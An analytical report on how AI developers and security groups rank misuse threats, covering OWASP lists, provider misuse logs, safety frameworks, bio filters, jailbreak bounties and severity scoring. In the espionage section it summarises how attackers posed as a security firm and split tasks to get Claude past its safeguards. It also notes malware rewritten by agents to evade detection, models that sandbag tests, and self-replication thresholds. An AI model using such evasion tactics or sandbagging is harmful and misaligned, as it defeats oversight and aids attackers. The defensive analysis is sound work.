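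Many companies instead start from a ranked list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language model applications ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and supply chain weaknesses third. The list is based on expert opinion. For the first edition, in 2023, contributors proposed 43 threats and voted in several rounds to narrow them to ten.

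OWASP's older list for web applications gives data a larger role. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from the results of security tests and two from a survey of practitioners. It added the survey because test data lag behind new kinds of flaws, which take testers years to learn to detect reliably. OWASP also counted how many applications had at least one flaw of a given kind, instead of adding up all the flaws, so that an automated scanner that reported one mistake thousands of times would not decide the ranking.

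Even the web list measures how common flaws are, which can differ from how often attackers use them. The language model list can include a risk before anyone has recorded an attack, so it avoids the main fault of a frequency ranking. But the experts who vote on it have read the same research papers, so they may rank a widely discussed attack above a more damaging one.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign as a count of one

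In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, the group tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt.

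Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning the targets. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what first alerted it to the group. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

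Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no category for this, so the technique counts leave out the most important feature of the attack. The campaign used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the typical account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. If each technique counted once, the campaign would make up about 0.2% of the 13,873 observations.

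If Anthropic had added a category for intrusions run mostly by AI and ranked its categories by number of cases, the new category would have had one case, far behind the hundreds of accounts that used Claude to write malware. Counting the roughly 30 targets instead would have moved it up, but it would still have been far from the top.

One case is also very weak evidence about the underlying rate. Even if Anthropic detected every such campaign, one in a year would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The company needed other evidence, such as how hard the campaign would be to copy, to decide how much the case mattered.

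The method was easy to copy. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download similar software, such as PentAGI. A team that waited for the number of recorded cases to rise before responding would have lost up to ten months.

This is only one example, and people remember it because the method spread. Anthropic has not published how many other new methods appeared once and did not spread. A team that treated every first case as the start of a trend would waste some effort, though perhaps not much if it only had to investigate each one.

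### Attackers that a provider can't see

A provider is probably more likely to detect some kinds of misuse than others. A request to write ransomware is fairly easy to recognize, but a request to list the accounts on a network could come from a thief or the network's administrator. Part of the gap between malware development and lateral movement may therefore come from how easily Anthropic's filters recognize each.

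A count of zero is just as hard to interpret, because it can have several explanations. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026. It points out that these models have strong safeguards, which may well have stopped or deterred attackers. But Anthropic did not release Fable for general use until June. Attackers might also have found the older models good enough, or avoided detection.

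Banned users can also return or move to another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If a banned group opens five new accounts, the account count rises by five, but the number of attackers stays the same. The ban looks like a complete success if the group moves to a competitor, because its count falls to zero.

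OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different models at different stages. When they do, no single company has a record of the whole operation. Some of the work may not involve AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of what it published.

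Stolen accounts also make the record misleading. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's September report stole companies' access keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. During that time, their requests would have appeared to come from the paying customer.

Openly released models leave the largest gap in the records. Anyone can run one on their own computers, and its developer then receives no record of the requests. Investigators such as Mandiant sometimes find traces later on a victim's machines, but they can't always tell which model the attacker used. Attackers have the strongest reason to switch to these models when hosted services refuse their requests, so the most harmful requests may be the first to disappear from the hosted services' logs. Some attackers will stay, however, because hosted models are often more capable.

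Victims' logs also have gaps when attackers use AI to avoid detection. Anthropic's report describes an espionage group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If the products detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it passed. The security companies' records would contain the versions their products detected, but the group used the undetected ones against its targets.

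The number of entries in a log can be far smaller than the number of victims. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A log could record this as one intrusion, about 200 victims, or one banned account.

### What the records correct

Despite these gaps, the records show which attacks people choose to carry out. In 2025, security researchers published sophisticated prompt injections for stealing data. A ranking based on that research would probably have put them near the top, but Google found no significant use of them on the public web. Attackers might be using them in private emails instead. Still, a company whose agent only reads public pages has some reason to deal with simpler attacks first.

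Guru and colleagues found that some standard methods of real intrusions, such as tampering with cloud services, were relatively uncommon among the ways people used Claude. In *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group says that recent AI-run attacks exploited flaws that companies had left unfixed, only faster and on a larger scale, and did not rely on "groundbreaking methods". This supports repairing known flaws quickly, as a company following a frequency ranking would do.

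Defenders can also learn from a log without ranking by its counts. Anthropic responded to the 832 accounts by improving its detection of the techniques most common among high-risk users, even those that few accounts used. It is also developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own. Both times, it relied on observed attacks but gave rare cases more weight than a ranking by count would.

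### Reporting flaws before attackers use them

Researchers and ordinary users often find flaws that don't appear in any record of attacks. There are well-established ways to report software flaws, but Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lacks them. People who find a flaw may not know whom to tell, or may fear that the company will ban or sue them for testing its model.

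Their paper proposes that researchers report flaws on a standard form, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. It also proposes that AI companies accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who follow the rules for testing. Under the third proposal, a shared center would pass each report to every company that might be affected.

The third proposal matters because attacks often work on more than one company's model. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, for example, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. If only Anthropic had received them, the other developers would have had no record of attacks that could defeat their models.

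Parts of a system for reporting AI vulnerabilities and incidents already exist. Google pays outside researchers who report flaws in its AI products. In 2024, MITRE started a program for organizations to share anonymized reports of AI incidents. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. These programs differ in who can take part and what they cover, and AI has no equivalent of the CVE list.

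Reports of this kind can reveal a new attack before it harms anyone. But their number reflects what researchers look for and what companies pay for, so a company that ranked flaws by the number of reports would repeat some of the same errors. A single reproducible report of a serious flaw can justify a repair.

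## How frontier AI developers rank threats with few or no recorded cases

Leading AI developers give high priority to some threats with almost no recorded cases. AI help with biological weapons is the clearest example. A frequency ranking would put it near the bottom, so the developers use other criteria, which they publish in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists the catastrophic threats a company watches for, the abilities a model would need to make each threat real, and the safeguards the company plans for models with those abilities.

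### How the frameworks select threats

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, covers only the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It sets four thresholds, each describing something that AI systems might become able to do:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons,
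- replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse,
- carry out sabotage, inside an AI company for example, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely,
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

A model can cross any of these thresholds before anyone has misused it.

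Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

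Past incidents could help show that a danger is plausible, but a threat with a long record is less likely to meet the novelty criterion. The measurability criterion can exclude a severe threat that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI keeps a second list of areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet all five criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological threats, and models that deliberately underperform on tests.

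OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by investigating misuse. Influence operations dominate its recent misuse reports but are not on its list of catastrophic threats. OpenAI still bans the accounts responsible, through a separate process that relies much more on observed cases than the framework does.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. DeepMind identifies the ways a model could cause such harm, then works out the minimum abilities it would need. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the aim as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added another set of levels in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticized the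 framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

| Developer | Threats tracked | How the company selects them | Role of recorded incidents in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Potential for catastrophe | No threshold requires one |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Five criteria, all required | Not one of the five criteria |
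| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Abilities needed to cause severe harm | No critical level requires one |

The three companies build similar models and can read the same research, but their lists differ. DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI handles outside its own list. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company names offensive cyber operations as one of four priority risks in its proposed rules for AI developers. Severity rankings therefore depend a good deal on judgment, just as frequency rankings depend on how an analyst groups the attacks.

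### Biological weapons, from threshold to filter

Anthropic (2026) includes biological misuse among the seven kinds of harm in its September threat report. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five biological cases, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The company's earlier analysis of cyber misuse covered 832 banned accounts. These counts come from different periods and selection methods, so their ratio means little, but a ranking by count would put cyber misuse far ahead.

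Anthropic instead ranks biological misuse by testing how much its models would help an attacker. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working weapon, but the comparison measured the model's contribution directly and didn't depend on any recorded attack. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them.

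Anthropic was more certain by September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic chose safeguards based on how it expected an attack to happen. When it revised its policy in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any forbidden request, more likely to give them that access than theft of the model. Anthropic prioritized filters on users' conversations over protection against the most sophisticated insiders based on this reasoning, not on a count of past jailbreaks or thefts.

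Records became useful once the filters were running, because they showed how often the filters blocked harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it tuned the safeguards cautiously and sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

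Last month's false alarms are a good guide to next month's, because biologists with ordinary questions aren't trying to deceive the filter. But the count measures only how often the filter gets in the way of legitimate users, not how much harm it prevents. A company that looked only at the count would see thousands of annoyed biologists and hardly any attackers, and would probably remove the filter.

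### Paying people to create the missing records

A developer without real attacks to study can pay people to attempt them. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, each requiring a jailbreak to get answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level using different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. The prizes depended on how much a jailbreak could unlock, so minor successes would have earned nothing, no matter how many there were.

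Anthropic has since automated much of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. The company set this goal because it expected attackers more sophisticated than its bounty programs could simulate.

It met the goal on October 6, 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 24 combinations of eight bounty challenges and three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs had stayed open for weeks or months.

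This gives defenders some information that a log lacks, since they can find and repair a weakness before anyone uses it. But the system searched for ways past known filters on challenges that Anthropic had written, so it can find new jailbreaks for threats already on the list but would not reveal a threat that the list omits.

A high ranking also doesn't guarantee that the safeguard is switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that biological filters did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters couldn't raise alarms during those exchanges, so the lack of alarms doesn't show whether anyone misused the model. Frequent attacks might have exposed the gap sooner.

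### Cyber misuse, where cases are plentiful

Developers have far more records of cyber misuse, yet they still base their largest decisions on capability tests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, not on attacks. It also slowed the model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

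The framework offered less guidance on what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to critical capabilities. Identifying a severe threat early has limited value without a planned response.

Anthropic's detailed rules for cyber requests give observed attacks a larger role. When it made Fable 5 available again worldwide in July 2026, Anthropic divided requests into four categories:

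- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, disguising malware or sabotaging power systems, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or moving through a network, which security professionals also do as part of authorized tests.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and installing patches.

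The filters aim to block the first two categories and allow the fourth. They also block many requests in the third as a precaution, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic says it prohibits the first category because the potential for harm is high and attackers often do these things. Disguising code is certainly common among attackers, since most of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to disguise files or code. But the category also includes attacks on the internet's basic routing and naming systems, and their inclusion depends much more on the damage they could do than on how often they happen.

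The high-risk category includes lateral movement, the rare technique that was the strongest marker of dangerous users among the banned accounts. The filters therefore treat it almost as strictly as the common techniques.

The company moved some of these boundaries within two months as models and other tools improved. In July it planned to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. According to the September system card, everyone would be able to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. For other cyber requests, the company kept a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

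Anthropic also varies its safeguards by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards, and that organizations can apply for the less restricted version for cybersecurity or biomedical research. This makes safeguards against rare threats less disruptive, because some of the legitimate users whom the filters would block can ask for an exemption.

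### Ranking jailbreaks without counting them

A developer that invites reports of jailbreaks soon has to decide which ones to fix first. Anthropic published a draft scale for this in July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and it combines scores for four properties:

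- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could learn or find it.

None of these depends on how many people have tried the jailbreak. The first two describe the harm it could do, and the other two describe how soon someone might cause it, so the scale measures roughly the same things as expected loss. It adds the scores instead of multiplying them, which is reasonable because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Scores on such a scale work roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

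If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the calculation stops and its severity is 0, however popular it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

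A frequency ranking would probably get this example backward. Before December 2021, the log would contain few or no attacks using the flaw, but years later automated scanners might still make thousands of attempts.

The scale can underrate secret jailbreaks. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can get the lowest score for discoverability, even though an attacker may have found it too and be saving it for later. Anthropic allows its staff to raise the calculated severity for reasons such as the lack of a quick fix, but never to lower it. This protects against underrating a strange new jailbreak, but if staff raise too many scores, the top of the queue will fill up and the ranking will become less useful.

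The draft's scores also have not been shown to predict harm. EPSS can be tested each month against the flaws attackers exploit, but a severe jailbreak that the company fixes promptly may never cause damage that could confirm its score.

### Deciding when the tests stop working

Capability tests, like logs, can stop being informative. Once a model passes every task, a better model cannot score higher. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident about an unreleased system called Model 2 because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes it.

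Companies may then have to rely on forecasts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one.

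Acting on forecasts gives a company more time to prepare, which matters when safeguards take months to build. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Incidents short of a catastrophe can still change a company's assessment. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. But the change depended on the company noticing the incidents and deciding they were relevant.

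### How much weight unobserved threats deserve

Critics of this approach want evidence that AI makes a threat worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that analysts should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of openly released models for many kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

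Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is a useful concept, and Anthropic applies it when scoring capability gain on its severity scale. But a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that its own model adds little, even though together they have added a great deal. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that the risk from its models is smaller relative to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

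Another objection is that speculative threats draw attention away from harms that happen every day. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public concern, not how companies assign staff. Safety researchers assigned to biological weapons could still have less time to work on scams.

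Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce more evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents.

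The historical comparison only partly supports them, because it uses cases where the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms and count the burden of the precautions. Tobacco companies were also disputing years of data on sick smokers, whereas the debate over biological weapons is about an event that hasn't happened.

The International AI Safety Report, which experts nominated by about 30 countries help to oversee, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to a threat that develops quickly.

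Waiting for incidents is a poor way to resolve the dilemma when the potential harm is very large. Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents half of the attacks that would each cause $100 billion in damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if, without it, such attacks would happen more than once every 1,000 years on average. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. The first attack would cause as much damage as the safeguard would cost over 2,000 years.

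Critics are uneasy because nobody can tell from experience whether the disaster would happen once in 500 years, which justifies the safeguard, or once in 2,000, which does not. Someone who wants the safeguard can always propose the higher rate. If ten teams each described a different $100 billion disaster, a company that believed them all would spend $500 million a year on safeguards.

The disagreement is smaller when both sides accept evidence other than incidents. Critics want added risk measured against a control group, and advocates of precaution want it measured before any attack. The 2025 trial of weapon planning did both. If people with the model had done no better in the trial than people with the internet, the case for the filters would have been much weaker.

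### Errors in ranking by scenario

People can find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one even when it is less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every case of the second event is also a case of the first.

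In an AI threat scenario, an attacker must want to cause mass deaths, get past the filters, obtain materials, make the weapon and release it. Each added step makes the scenario less likely but easier to imagine. If each step has a 20% chance and the steps are independent, the full sequence has a 0.032% chance. Estimating each step separately can help, provided that analysts remember the steps are often related. For example, someone skilled enough to make a weapon is also more likely to be able to obtain the materials.

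A list of scenarios can also make people forget what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a study in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have moved those cases to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of them. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Readers of a threat list may likewise underweight novel attacks, since they are likely to assume that the list is nearly complete.

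The first version of Anthropic's policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. The revision shows that developers can correct a scenario ranking, but Anthropic did so by reconsidering the scenario rather than by comparing a forecast with an outcome.

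A few studies have compared forecasts with what later happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked predictions from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity against events up to mid-2025. Both subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. People who were more worried about human extinction were about as accurate on near-term events as people who were less worried, so short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term warnings to trust.

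In another 2025 study, the same institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts about AI and epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI not to reach that level before 2030, but tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio suggested that a model had already reached it by April 2025.

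These experts expected the capability to arrive later than it did, which is the opposite of the mistake that critics of speculative threats warn about. Their estimate of the danger is much harder to check, because a decade without such an epidemic would be likely whether the yearly risk were 0.3% (a 97% chance) or 1.5% (an 86% chance).
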